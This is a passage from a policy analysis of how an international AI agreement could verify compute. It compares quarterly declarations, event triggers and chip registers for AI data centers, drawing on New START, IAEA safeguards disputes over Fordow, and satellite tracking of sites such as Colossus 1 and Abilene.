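The Bureau asked the public whether quarterly was the right frequency and how it should collect and store such sensitive data. Some respondents wanted the rule to go further. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, asked for broader quarterly reports, a confidential channel for employees and a registry of chips (Chaudhry, 2024, *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for*). A registry would cover the finished hall better than any report about buildings, because the chips would be on record before they reached it.

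The rule never took effect, as far as public sources show. AGORA's entry of the same title (2024), part of a database of AI policy documents, still listed it as a proposal in November 2024. President Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025. The Defense Production Act remains, so a later administration could probably revive the rule without a new law, but the draft offers no evidence of whether companies would comply or how accurate their reports would be.

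### Who already reports this often?

New START limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia. According to *New START ABA*, the American article-by-article analysis of the treaty, each side updated its data after every six-month period, and the figures had to be accurate as of the period's last day. An earlier treaty, START, gave the two countries 30 days to send such an update. With that delay, the New START figures would be at most about seven months old, half the age that the Chemical Weapons Convention permits. The case for a short interval was weaker for missile forces, because they change much more slowly than AI data centers.

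New START also required a forecast, though only of reductions. Within 20 days of the start of each year, each side had to tell the other how many weapons of each type it planned to convert or eliminate.

The schedule didn't keep politics from stopping the exchange. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* describes how Russia suspended its participation in early 2023 and stopped sending data and notifications, and how the United States then stopped too. A treaty with annual declarations would have been just as easy to suspend. But a missing report is noticed sooner when reports are due every six months rather than every year, and sooner still when they are due quarterly.

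Domestic law requires some companies to report every month. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) uses Form EIA-860M to survey companies that expect to open a new power generator within the next 12 months. The EIA's instructions, in an edition from about 2019, ask for the generator's status at the end of each month and set the deadline at about the 15th of the next, so T + L is about 45 days. If data-center owners had to report construction on that schedule, even a 61-day installation would appear in a report before it was finished.

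The form also deals sensibly with the problem of projects that slip. Each planned generator has one of these codes:

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P | Planned, with no regulatory approvals started |
| L | Approvals pending |
| T | Approved, but not under construction |
| U | Under construction, up to half complete |
| V | Under construction, more than half complete |
| TS | Construction complete, but not yet in commercial operation |
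| OP | Operating |
| IP | Cancelled or postponed indefinitely |

Codes like these would let an AI forecast list a speculative project without giving it the same weight as a building that already has a roof. TS would be especially useful for cases like Meta's halls in Temple, Texas, which looked complete from outside when Epoch still listed them at zero. Inspectors who saw that code in a declaration would have known to expect chips at any time.

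The monthly form is short because a longer annual form collects most of the information. The annual form takes about 16 hours to fill in, by the EIA's current estimate, and describes existing equipment as of 31 December. The monthly update took an average of 18 minutes in the older edition. It arrives with last month's answers already printed, and a company with no changes ticks a box. States could divide an AI declaration in the same way, reporting maps, owners and building plans once a year and the number of working chips every month or quarter.

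A notice in the Federal Register (2025) proposes to continue the monthly survey for another three years, with an estimated 508 respondents. The same programme collects hourly operating data from the 63 organizations that balance supply and demand on the grid in the contiguous United States. Those organizations have to measure this data anyway, just as operators of large AI clusters have to track how many of their chips are working.

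Power generators are easier to forecast than data centers because most take long enough to plan and build that they can be included in a 12-month forecast. Their owners also report to their own government, not to a foreign rival. The survey shows that frequent reports are practical for companies, but not that states would agree to share them.

### Cost and secrecy

The paperwork would be cheap. For the 2024 proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security expected at most 15 companies to exceed the thresholds and estimated a total burden of 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, that is about 83 hours per company per quarter, or two working weeks for one person. At the $94.99 an hour that the EIA uses for its surveys, the total would be about $475,000 a year, less than 1% of what xAI paid for the building on Tulane Road.

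These figures leave out the cost to the government and to any inspectorate, which would have to read four times as many reports and check at least some of them. Some countries would also find it harder to collect the data. But few sites are large enough to matter so far, and frequent reports should leave inspectors with fewer lawful mismatches to investigate.

Companies are likely to object more to what they would have to disclose. A quarterly count of chips would show competitors how fast a company was growing, and a forecast would show them where it planned to build before it had secured the land and power. Some of this is already public. SpaceX gives investors the combined power draw of its chips each quarter, and Oracle has told investors how many Abilene buildings it has delivered. Neither publishes the site-by-site forecast that an agreement would need.

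The 2024 proposal would have treated everything companies submitted as confidential, but the EIA can publish almost everything on its monthly form under the company's name, apart from the details of the people who filled it in.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, member states can ask for a list of each other's declared plant sites, with names, owners, addresses and main activities, but production capacity, past quantities and forecasts have to go only to the treaty's secretariat. An AI agreement could similarly have states report chip counts and plans to the inspectorate, with everyone else receiving only site locations.

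For some governments, the locations would be the most sensitive part, because an enemy could use them to plan bombing or sabotage. Baker thinks this risk is manageable and compares it with nuclear arms control. Nearly all states disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. He also cites a report in which the IAEA found no substantiated leak of its inspection data since 1970, although the agency was assessing its own record.

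The comparison with weapon bases is limited because a gigawatt data center can't be dispersed. Under START, either side could suspend the whole verification system in a crisis while it dispersed its nuclear forces, which would make an old list of locations less useful to an attacker. However, satellites can already find data centers of that size, and Epoch publishes their locations, so an official list would give an attacker little new information about the largest sites. It would reveal more about smaller or military sites, and about those that exist only as plans.

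## Would event triggers close the gap?

An event trigger requires a state to report a specified step, such as a chip delivery, within a set number of days before or after it happens. If states had five days to report the start of work on a site, other governments would have had about eleven weeks' warning of Colossus 1, whereas a quarterly report could have arrived after training began. A trigger on chip deliveries would also cover a company that fills a finished building with chips, the case that forecasts and quarterly reports handle worst.

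The arithmetic is simpler than for annual declarations, because no one has to wait for a reference date. If an event happens E days before the chips start working, and the state has d days after the event to report it, then

warning = E − d

A negative result is the time a site operates undeclared. If the state must report in advance, d is negative and the warning gets longer. Even a rule that gives no warning would help a great deal. Requiring states to report a site within five days of switching it on would cut the longest undeclared operating time from 455 days under annual declarations to five.

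### Ten steps from decision to training

The table gives E for ten steps that an agreement could use as triggers. For Colossus 1, E is measured back from the first training on 22 July 2024, and for Abilene from 26 September 2025, Epoch's date for the first working building.

| Step | Colossus 1 (days) | Abilene (days) | What a trigger on this step would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision or financing | 89 to 134 | More than 483 | Decisions without a dated record |
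| Lease or purchase | Not public | Not public | Buildings the company already owns |
| Permit | 47 at most | At least 269 | Sites that are exempt from permits |
| Power contract | 47 at most | Not public | Sites that generate their own power |
| Start of work | 80 to 89 | 483 | New chips in finished halls |
| Cooling installed | Not public | Not public | Halls that already have cooling |
| Chips shipped | More than 19 | More than 88 | Chips already at the site |
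| First rack received | 19 | 88 to 117 | Chips already at the site |
| Power switched on | About 0 | About 0 | New uses of working chips |
| First large training run | 0 | 0 or less | Chips doing other work |

The decision comes first, but its date is the hardest to establish. At Abilene it isn't obvious whether Crusoe's, Oracle's or OpenAI's decision would count. A loan agreement has a date and a lender who can confirm it, but one loan can pay for several sites, and a rich company may not need a loan.

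A deed of sale also has a clear date, though the sale may not happen early in the project. xAI bought the Tulane Road building for Colossus 2 in March 2025, after crews had begun clearing land beside it.

Permits and power contracts are well documented, but they depend on domestic law, so a government could avoid a permit trigger by no longer requiring the permit. They also sometimes come after the work has started. Colossus 1 still lacked the regional power company's approval 47 days before training began. In New Mexico, crews were starting on the foundations ten months before the planned hearing on the power plant's air permit.

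The start of work is a better trigger because outsiders can check it. Epoch and xAI disagree by only nine days about when work began at Colossus 1. Cooling equipment is just as visible from above but appears much later. At Colossus 2, the first chips were running at most 41 days after Epoch counted the chillers.

Chip shipments are the easiest events to define. The seller and the buyer both keep records, so an inspectorate can compare two reports of the same delivery. But the destination can change after a company places its order. In 2024 Musk reportedly had Nvidia redirect chips reserved for Tesla to his other companies, including xAI. A notice triggered by the order would have listed those chips under Tesla. The notice therefore has to name the site that will receive the chips, and the rule has to cover later moves.

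The power at Colossus 1 came on in stages over several weeks, so an agreement that used switching on the power as a trigger would need to define it precisely, for example as the first day on which a site's chips draw more than 1 MW.

### Retrofits and small additions

A trigger on new construction would have missed Colossus 1, because it was housed in an existing factory. To cover retrofits, an agreement has to name work that every large site needs. Installing heavy electrical equipment is a good candidate. The first mobile generators reached Memphis around May 2024, between 52 and 82 days before training began.

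Thresholds create another loophole. Suppose states must report any project of at least 50,000 H100e, and a company adds 45,000 at one site every two months. After a year it has installed 270,000 without triggering a report. Counting everything that arrived at the site over the past twelve months would fix this, because the second batch would bring the total to 90,000 and require a notice.

A company could also spread its chips over several nearby buildings. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues counts chips as one cluster if they share a location, work on the same job or have links between machines faster than 25 gigabits per second, and it forbids splitting up a cluster to escape the rules. A network test like this would have settled whether Microsoft's project next to Abilene belonged to the same site, if inspectors could see the cables.

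### Why the IAEA moved its trigger

Nuclear inspectors have worked with both a late trigger and an early one. Each state's safeguards agreement with the IAEA sets out general principles, and a separate document, the Subsidiary Arrangements, contains the working details. Code 3.1 of that document governs when the state must tell the agency about a new plant and supply its design.

The 1976 version asked for this information "normally no later than 180 days" before the plant was due to receive nuclear material. According to Acton's *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility* (2009), the IAEA found that this left too little time to plan and prepare its inspections. The IAEA's Board changed the code in 1992. States must now report a plant as soon as they decide to build it or authorize its construction, whichever comes first.

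The change came soon after inspectors learned how far Iraq had got with a secret weapons programme. Baker writes that inspections at the time concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. An earlier trigger can't reveal a secret plant, but it lets inspectors establish a violation sooner once they find one. Under the 1976 code, a half-built enrichment plant in a satellite photograph could be lawful, and inspectors might have to wait years to find out whether it was. The newer code makes an unreported plant a violation from the day of the decision to build it.

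### The dispute over Fordow

Iran accepted the newer code in February 2003, shortly after the discovery of its secret enrichment plant at Natanz. On 29 March 2007 it told the agency that it had "suspended" the newer code and would return to the 1976 version, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007). Iran Watch's *IAEO* (2007) describes the decision as a reaction to the new resolution against Iran's nuclear programme that the UN Security Council had passed five days earlier.

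On 21 September 2009, Iran informed the agency that it was building another enrichment plant at Fordow, near Qom. It said construction had begun in the second half of 2007 and the plant would operate in 2011. Whether the notice was early or late depends on which version of Code 3.1 applied. If the first uranium had been due on 1 January 2011, the 1976 version would have required notice by 5 July 2010, so Iran was more than nine months early. Under the newer version, Iran was 21 to 27 months late, even by its own dates.

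Iran argued in 2007 that its parliament had not ratified the newer code. *The Qom Enrichment Facility* (JURIST, 2010), a commentary by the lawyer Dan Joyner, sets out the resulting argument that Iran owed only 180 days' notice. Joyner also doubted that Subsidiary Arrangements are legally binding, as Persbo explains in *Acton vs Joyner* (2010).

The IAEA replied that Article 39 of the safeguards agreement doesn't let a state change the arrangements on its own, and that the agreement has no procedure for suspending them. Acton adds that Iran's parliament never ratified the original arrangements either, and that Iran regularly accepted other changes to them without a vote. If ratification were essential, the 1976 version would also be invalid.

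The IAEA seems to have had the better argument, because under the agreement, changes need the consent of both sides. But six months before Iran disclosed Fordow, the IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009) concluded that although Iran's return to the old code was inconsistent with the Subsidiary Arrangements, it was difficult to call this a breach of the safeguards agreement as such. The agreement requires design information only "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrives, and for about 22 years the IAEA had accepted 180 days as early enough.

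After inspecting the plant, the agency found that Iran's failure to report it was inconsistent with its obligations. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) adds that the late notice made inspectors less confident that Iran had no other hidden plants. The IAEA (2009) then formally urged Iran to apply the newer code and confirm that it hadn't decided to build anything else.

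Iran and the IAEA still disagree about whether the newer code is binding. Iran stopped applying it again in February 2021. In a letter reprinted in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), it called the code a voluntary measure tied to the 2015 nuclear deal, which the United States had left. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) still describes the code as a legal obligation and says that, among states with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement, only Iran doesn't apply it. Iran has publicly announced new reactors without giving the agency early design information for any of them. It has also declared an enrichment plant whose exact location the agency doesn't know, so an AI agreement should require the data center's address in the first notice.

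### When did Iran decide to build Fordow?

The date of the decision mattered legally because, if Iran decided before 29 March 2007, it broke the newer code while even Iran accepted that the code applied. The IAEA's satellite images showed construction at the site from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006 onwards. Several governments told the agency that design work on the plant had begun in 2006.

Iran responded to the images by saying that the site was one of several emergency centres it had prepared in case of military attack, and that its atomic energy organization received it only in the second half of 2007. On this account, Fordow was a retrofit, and the early construction had nothing to do with uranium. To check this, the IAEA asked to speak to the project manager and the designers and to see the original engineering drawings.

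An AI agreement that used the decision to build as a trigger would invite the same dispute. A government could say that a company had built a warehouse and only later decided to fill it with chips, and that might be true. A trigger based on the start of electrical work or the first chip delivery would be much harder to dispute.

Iran also said it had chosen Fordow because its main enrichment plant was under threat of attack. The agency counts both plants among the declared plants affected by Israeli and American attacks in June 2025. Governments that fear attack may conclude that early notices are dangerous, whatever the legal position.

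### Would 180 days suit a data center?

At a fast site, the 180-day version of Code 3.1 would require earlier notice than the version triggered by the decision to build, reversing their usual order. For xAI to start training on 22 July 2024 under a 180-day rule, it would have had to give notice by 24 January, 46 days before its first known talks with Memphis. If it had given notice on the day work began, by Epoch's dating, it couldn't have started training until 21 October. A rule triggered by the decision would have given at most 134 days' warning.

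At Abilene, the newer code would still have given earlier notice, because notice of the decision would have come before any work began. A 180-day notice would not have been due until 30 March 2025, ten months after land clearing.

Requiring notice a fixed period before operation makes builders wait if they could finish sooner. It guarantees inspectors the full period, which a trigger on an early step can't do when the remaining steps take only weeks. The period doesn't have to be 180 days. Under a 60-day rule, xAI could have given notice when work began and lost no time.

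Inspectors reached Fordow on 26 October 2009, 35 days after Iran's letter and only eight days after they received the preliminary design information. They might need less time in a more cooperative country, and a data center is simpler to inspect than a half-built enrichment plant in a tunnel. But an agreement that provides less than a month's warning would have to arrange access in advance.

### Reporting changes within days

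New START combined data exchanges every six months with event triggers. Each side had five days to report most changes to its declared forces, such as the elimination of a missile launcher, and had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left its factory. The United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notices before Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The notices kept the declared figures up to date between exchanges, and each exchange provided a check on the notices.

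At recent growth rates, the world adds about 28 million H100e of AI chips a year. If the average consignment held 1,000 H100e and each required a notice, that would mean 28,000 notices a year, more than New START produced in twelve years. An inspectorate would have to process them by computer and choose a small share to check in person.

The European Union's AI Act ties its trigger to the use of computing power rather than to buildings. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model meets the law's test for especially powerful models, or after the company learns that the model will meet it. The law presumes that a model meets the test once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

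A training run on 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization would reach that threshold in about three days, so the notice could arrive on day 17. A run the size of Grok 4's would then have another 129 days left, enough time for someone to ask questions. Companies usually know how large a run will be before they start it, so the duty to report should often arise earlier.

The Act doesn't require anyone to report where the chips are. It also excludes AI that serves only military or national-security purposes, so it couldn't reveal the secret government projects that would most worry the parties to an international agreement. But it shows how to deal with a company putting existing chips to a new use, which no delivery or building permit would reveal.

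A treaty with a low compute limit would need notice before a training run starts. Scher and colleagues would have states report any run above 10²² FLOP in advance and provide the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the run's size. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, which would in effect make the trigger a licence.

### Notice before chips move

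The same draft has the most detailed chip-reporting rules of any AI proposal discussed here. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state would have to find every cluster larger than 16 H100e, move it into a declared facility if necessary, and submit a register. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them. States would have to renew it at least every 90 days.

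Between renewals, a state would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, at home or abroad. At Colossus 1 the first rack arrived 19 days before training began, so the inspectorate would have heard about it at least 33 days before training:

14 + 19 = 33 days

The warning would have been 75 days for the full 100,000 chips and between 102 and 131 days for Abilene's first building. These figures are counted from when the chips arrived, and the time in transit would add a little more.

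Thirty-three days is two fewer than inspectors needed to reach Fordow. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by making the notice a request, so the chips can't move until the treaty's technical body approves the transfer. Inspectors may also watch the transfer. The draft presumes approval for sales between member states, so in practice the body would mostly delay shipments that looked suspicious. Scher and colleagues also want declared facilities to be easy to reach, for example within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights.

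The scheme is weakest in its first 120 days, when no register exists. In that time, a cluster of 100,000 H100s that was already running could perform 4.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about four-fifths of Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. Scher and colleagues mention a staged alternative, in which states would declare and centralize sites above 100,000 H100e within ten days and those above 10,000 in the next thirty days. That would cut the largest sites' unmonitored computing to less than a tenth of Grok 4's, but they worry that staging would give states more opportunities to hide chips.

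### Would a register make site declarations secondary?

If an inspectorate knew where every AI chip was, it would also know where every AI data center was. It might not know about a new site while the building was empty, but the site's first chips would appear in the register before they arrived. On this view, it hardly matters whether states list their sites monthly or yearly.

The argument is sound as long as the register is complete. For that, the first inventory must include nearly all existing chips, and every new chip must enter the register when it is made.

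Small gaps in the inventory matter a lot. Epoch estimates that roughly 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025. If the inventory missed 1% of them, 200,000 H100e would be outside the register, twice the capacity of the first stage of Colossus 1. A country that held them all could train a model on the scale of Grok 4 in about 73 days. As tracked production grew, the missing chips would become a smaller share of the world's total, but their computing capacity would stay the same.

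New chips are easier to track, because few companies can make them. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring them from the factories that make the processors and their specialized memory, through packaging, sale and delivery, until they are in a declared facility. Any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. A broken chip would stay on the register as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction.

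None of this exists yet, and a country outside the agreement could make or buy chips without telling anyone. Until states build such a register, reports about sites remain necessary. Even afterwards, a notice that work has begun on a large site would give inspectors months to prepare instead of weeks.

### Quarterly totals with three triggers

An agreement could combine these pieces without waiting for a complete register. Each quarter, with 30 days to file, a state would report the number of AI chips at each declared site. The total should include chips in storage, because a company can switch those on within weeks. The state would also report three kinds of event:

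- the start of work on any site meant for 10,000 H100e or more, within five days, including work inside an existing building, with the address and the planned capacity of each phase;
- any chip transfer that brings a site's arrivals over the past twelve months to 10,000 H100e or more, 14 days in advance;
- any training run above the agreement's limit for reporting, before it starts.

The table compares this design with quarterly reports alone, assuming that those reports cover construction, that the builder starts just after a reference date, and that deliveries for the two expansions began at the start of the known building period.

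| Case | First notice under the combined design | Warning from that notice | Quarterly reports alone, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, first training | Start of work | 75 to 84 days | Report due 32 to 41 days too late |
| Colossus 1, doubling complete | Chip transfer | 106 days | Report due 29 days too late |
| Colossus 2, first cluster complete | Start of work | 187 to 228 days | 71 to 112 days' warning |
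| Colossus 2, expansion of spring 2026 complete | Chip transfer | 84 days | Report due 51 days too late |
| Abilene, first building running | Start of work | 478 days | 362 days' warning |
| A finished hall, training 19 days after the first rack | Chip transfer | 33 days | Report due 102 days too late |
| A forbidden run on chips already declared | Training run | Some warning, if the state is honest | None, because the reports only count chips |

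The triggers make the most difference to expansions and finished halls. They add little at Abilene, where any sensible rule on construction would have given a year's notice of the first building. Transfer notices would still have been useful there, because each later building received about 127,000 H100e and would have needed its own notice. Inspectors could have followed the campus as it grew, instead of relying on Oracle's posts and Crusoe's press releases.

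The 10,000 H100e threshold is a compromise. A site just below it could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, a quarter of the Grok 4 figure. That may be tolerable in an agreement about the very largest models. The threshold would not work under a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, because the same site could reach that ceiling in three days. Lowering the threshold to 16 H100e, as in MIRI's draft, would solve that problem but require many more notices.

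The quarterly totals are there to catch missing transfer notices. For each site,

chips at the end = chips at the start + arrivals − departures − certified destructions

Suppose a site reports 100,000 chips at the end of March, and the notices for the next three months show 40,000 arriving and 10,000 leaving. The June total should be 130,000. If inspectors count 150,000, someone has moved 20,000 chips without giving notice.

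The IAEA does similar accounting for uranium, which is harder to track. Over roughly a year to October 2009, it confirmed that 10,412 kg of uranium gas went into the centrifuges at Natanz and 9,894 kg came out. It attributed the 518 kg difference mainly to material held up in the plant's cold traps. Chips don't get held up in equipment this way, so a 5% difference at a data center would need a much better explanation. Inspectors would still have to read serial numbers as well as count chips, since a state could replace a missing H100 with a cheaper chip in a similar casing.

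## Would anyone notice a site that was not declared?

All these rules depend on the state sending its reports. If it doesn't, the other parties have to find the site themselves. They would probably notice a gigawatt campus within months, but a site like the first stage of Colossus 1, which outsiders learned of from a press release, would be easier to miss.

Finding a site may not be enough, either. Until a report is due, an unlisted site breaks no reporting rule.

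### What a deadline changes

If a satellite image shows an unlisted data center, other governments can ask about it at any time. Before the deadline for declaring it, the state can reply that the site will be in its next report, which may well be true. After the deadline, the image is evidence of a breach, and the other governments can demand an explanation or an inspection.

The public learned of Colossus 1 on 5 June 2024. If the United States had belonged to an agreement at the time and never reported the site, the choice of deadline would have made almost a year's difference.

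| Reporting rule | Report due | When others could first allege a breach | Compared with 5 June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of work, within five days | 29 April 2024 | 30 April 2024 | 36 days earlier |
| Quarterly, including construction, 30 days to file | 30 July 2024 | 31 July 2024 | 56 days later |
| Quarterly, working sites only, 30 days to file | 30 October 2024 | 31 October 2024 | 148 days later |
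| Annual, 90 days to file | 31 March 2025 | 1 April 2025 | 300 days later |

The Memphis site would first be declared on the same annual date whether or not states must declare construction, because work there began after the reference date of 31 December 2023. By 1 April 2025, xAI had been using the site for eight months and had doubled the number of chips. Other governments could have followed this in the news, but they could not have alleged a breach.

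The reporting deadline matters less if the site breaks another rule. For example, under a ban on new AI data centers above a certain size, building the site would itself be a violation. Deadlines matter most in agreements that let states build but require them to disclose what they build.

Short deadlines also produce accidental breaches. If states sent 28,000 chip-transfer notices a year and 1% were late, there would be 280 breaches, most of them innocent. An inspectorate would need a way to correct small errors without treating each one as cheating.

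### What outsiders can see, and when

A short deadline is hard to enforce if nobody outside the country can tell when the event happened. Some of the main sources of evidence date a project much more precisely than others.

| Evidence | What it shows | When | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resolution images | Cleared land, foundations, roofs | About every three days, in clear weather | Little to see at a retrofit |
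| High-resolution images | Cooling units, generators, substations | Sporadically | Chips are indoors |
| Permits | Address, planned buildings, backup power | Often before or during construction | Many places don't publish them |
| Power connections | Roughly how much power a site can draw | From planning until the power comes on | Some sites generate their own |
| Chip sales | Totals for companies or countries | After the sale, often quarterly | No locations |

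The Federation of American Scientists published a guide to reading satellite images of data centers, written by an analyst who had also worked on Epoch's database. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels ten metres across, which is sharp enough to follow earthworks and large buildings. Identifying generators and substations requires pixels of 50 centimetres or less, and seeing the small fans on air-cooled chillers usually requires pixels smaller than 30 centimetres. A recent image that sharp can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars, and older images are easier to obtain.

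The guide checks company claims against images of a data center that Khazna, an Emirati company, is building in Ajman. An image from 3 May 2024, more than five months before Khazna announced the project, shows two fenced construction yards. Anyone looking at it could have seen that work had begun, but not what the building was for. In an April 2025 press release, Khazna said that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel still looked incomplete in August, though Khazna may have meant something else by its statement.

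The Federation concludes that satellite images are good for tracking construction at a known site but poor for finding unknown data centers. From above, a data hall can look like a warehouse. Loading bays and trucks along the edge of the building suggest a warehouse, while cooling units and generators suggest a data hall.

The guide divides construction into eight stages, from site clearing to commissioning. An analyst can learn little from the first six in a retrofit, because the building already has its foundations, frame, roof and walls. That leaves the cooling and power equipment and the final testing, which may take only weeks at a fast site. Heat-sensing satellites might help with the last stage. One launched in March 2026 has a resolution of 3.5 metres, which may be enough to distinguish a working hall from a finished but idle one, although the guide leaves this for future research.

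Permits can give much earlier warning. American data centers normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and according to Epoch AI the application often includes blueprints, the owner's name and the number of planned buildings. But 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* notes that state and local laws vary, so the public can't see all construction records. Even published records may be hard to recognize as belonging to a data center. Tom's Guide's *How to tell if Big Tech is secretly building an AI data* describes applications for "light industrial" land and projects with code names such as Project Sail, a nine-building campus in Georgia.

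A skilled search can still be quick. Cleanview says it took a few hours to link an unannounced 7.65 GW gas plant in West Texas to Amazon, which then confirmed the plan. But Cleanview had first spent two and a half years building a database, which it was advertising when it told the story. It also found that the developer Fermi America had not begun vertical construction on any data-center building at one site, although the company had stated on its website that the first stage was complete.

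Khazna and Fermi America both claimed more progress than they had made, but an inspectorate would worry more about a state that had built more than it admitted. xAI's extra gas turbines at Colossus 1 are a better test of that case. Aerial photographs revealed them, but only after someone had commissioned a flight over the site.

Analysts can use a site's power connection to check its size. The Federation compared a new substation at Colossus 1 with an existing one planned for 150 MW, and inferred that the new one could supply about the same. The local utility's figures matched this estimate. At a site with its own power plant, analysts have to count turbines instead.

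Chip sales show how much computing capacity exists, but not where it is or who uses it. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* notes that the underlying data come from financial reports and analysts' estimates. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses computing power without something like a "know your customer" rule, under which sellers must identify their buyers.

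### How much computing has a known address?

Outsiders have now located much more of the world's AI computing than they had a year ago. In November 2025, Epoch AI's database covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world total. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the share at an estimated 44% in September 2026, across 86 sites. By 30 November, Epoch AI listed 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power.

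If growth continued at recent rates, the world had about 35 million H100e running in early November. The database still covered only 45% of that, leaving about 19 million unlocated, though Epoch's margin of error puts the number anywhere from 8 to 25 million. Most of these are presumably in ordinary data centers that nobody is trying to hide. But a secret site with 100,000 H100e would be about half a percent of the unlocated total, far too little to show up as a discrepancy between chip sales and known sites.

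Epoch AI says many of the sites it misses are probably smaller than 100 MW. Sites that small used to be fairly safe to ignore, but chips now provide more computing capacity per megawatt. The first stage of Colossus 1, which surprised the industry in 2024, needed 139 MW for 100,000 H100e. At the power per H100e that Epoch now gives for Colossus 2, the same capacity would need about 84 MW. A site with that much computing capacity could now fall below the size at which Epoch's coverage becomes weak.

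The database also covers mostly American sites. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which uses Epoch's data, counts three Chinese sites among the 86 and attributes the small number to the limits of what open sources can verify. To compensate, Epoch includes smaller sites abroad than in the United States. China's less efficient chips make its sites somewhat easier to spot, because 100,000 H100e would need about 210 MW at the ratio of power to computing capacity at Huawei's Horinger campus.

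### What outsiders learned at Horinger

According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Huawei itself announced the Horinger campus, so outsiders didn't have to discover it. Analysts then used satellite images to work out how much of it was running.

Epoch AI relied partly on small signs of activity to judge whether the buildings were running. On 5 March 2026 it saw what looked like water vapour above some of Building 1's cooling towers, which suggested that the computers inside were still working. Building 4 had no visible vapour and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch judged that it wasn't yet running at full capacity. By 12 May, Building 4's fans were moving and cars were parked outside.

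The estimate of the site's power also agreed fairly well with other evidence. Xataka reports an estimate of 286 MW for four buildings, based on their cooling equipment. The substation can supply 304 MW and the backup generators 230 MW, so the three figures are within about 25% of one another.

Much of the remaining information came from Chinese sources. According to a local government notice, Building 2 had completed an official acceptance filing around 23 September 2026, and Epoch AI added three months to estimate when it would start running. The estimates of computing capacity used a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for the area's racks. A government that wanted to hide the campus would not have published either piece of information.

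The published timeline also has long gaps, including one of 267 days between 11 June 2025 and 5 March 2026. xAI could have built the first stage of Colossus 1 twice in that time. Low-resolution images would probably have revealed a new building during the gap, but perhaps not new machines in an existing building.

Even the shorter gaps between images would make a strict deadline hard to enforce. Building 4 reached full operation at some point in the 68 days between 5 March and 12 May. If China had reported on 10 May that the building had reached full operation four days earlier, nobody could have shown from these images that it had really done so in March. Outsiders can date the start of groundwork much more closely, to within a few days if the sky is clear, which is another reason to prefer the start of work as a trigger.

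Sometimes it is unclear even which company is using a site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes another campus in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 123,000 H100e, one and a half times as many as Horinger, and says only that ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses the chips. This uncertainty would matter less in an agreement between states, because China would have to declare the site whoever the customer was.

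### When did outsiders find out about Colossus 1?

The road that Epoch treats as the start of construction appeared on 24 April 2024. As far as public records show, nobody outside the project recognized its significance at the time. Epoch published its database of sites more than a year later, when the location was already famous.

The public learned of the site 42 days after the road appeared and 47 days before training began, because the Greater Memphis Chamber wanted to publicize the investment. On 9 July, 13 days before training began, the Memphis utility published a map of the site showing an existing 8 MW substation and a planned 150 MW one. A careful reader could have used the map to estimate roughly how large the project was.

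The utility drew its map on a Google Earth image taken in April 2023, about a year before the project began. Anyone who checked the site in that image would have seen an old factory and no sign of xAI.

Without the Chamber's announcement, the utility might not have published the map either. Neighbours would have noticed the trucks and generators, but might not have known what was going into the building. Musk would also have had to keep quiet about the start of training, which he announced the day it began. Nobody involved seriously tried to hide Colossus 1, so the record doesn't show how long it could have stayed secret.

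### Can a state hide a large data center?

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* argues that the largest data centers are very hard to keep secret. A gigawatt site needs cooling equipment that is easy to see from above, and thousands of people from many organizations help build it. Abilene had about 3,000 workers on site in July 2025. Epoch therefore considers the popular comparison with the Manhattan Project, the secret American effort to build the atomic bomb, somewhat misleading.

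Epoch doesn't discuss declarations there, but a supporter of annual reports could extend the argument to say that if satellites will find every large site, a yearly list only has to confirm what other governments already know. Governments also have more resources than a research group. ChinaTalk hopes the United States already keeps a credible secret estimate of China's computing power.

There is some good evidence that analysts can find large sites from very little information. Epoch AI's staff read that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched images of the area, saw freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings because they looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus campus.

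But they knew which county to search because the *New York Times* had reported it. Most of the sites outsiders have found came with a similar clue, such as a company announcement, a permit or a local newspaper report. A government hiding a site could keep its permits secret, forbid the companies to talk, and choose buildings and locations that attract less attention. Researchers might then have to search the whole country. The Federation says commercial images start at roughly $15 per square kilometre, so a single pass over an area the size of the United States would cost almost $150 million. Free images could narrow the search to newly cleared land, but retrofitting an existing building may not require clearing land.

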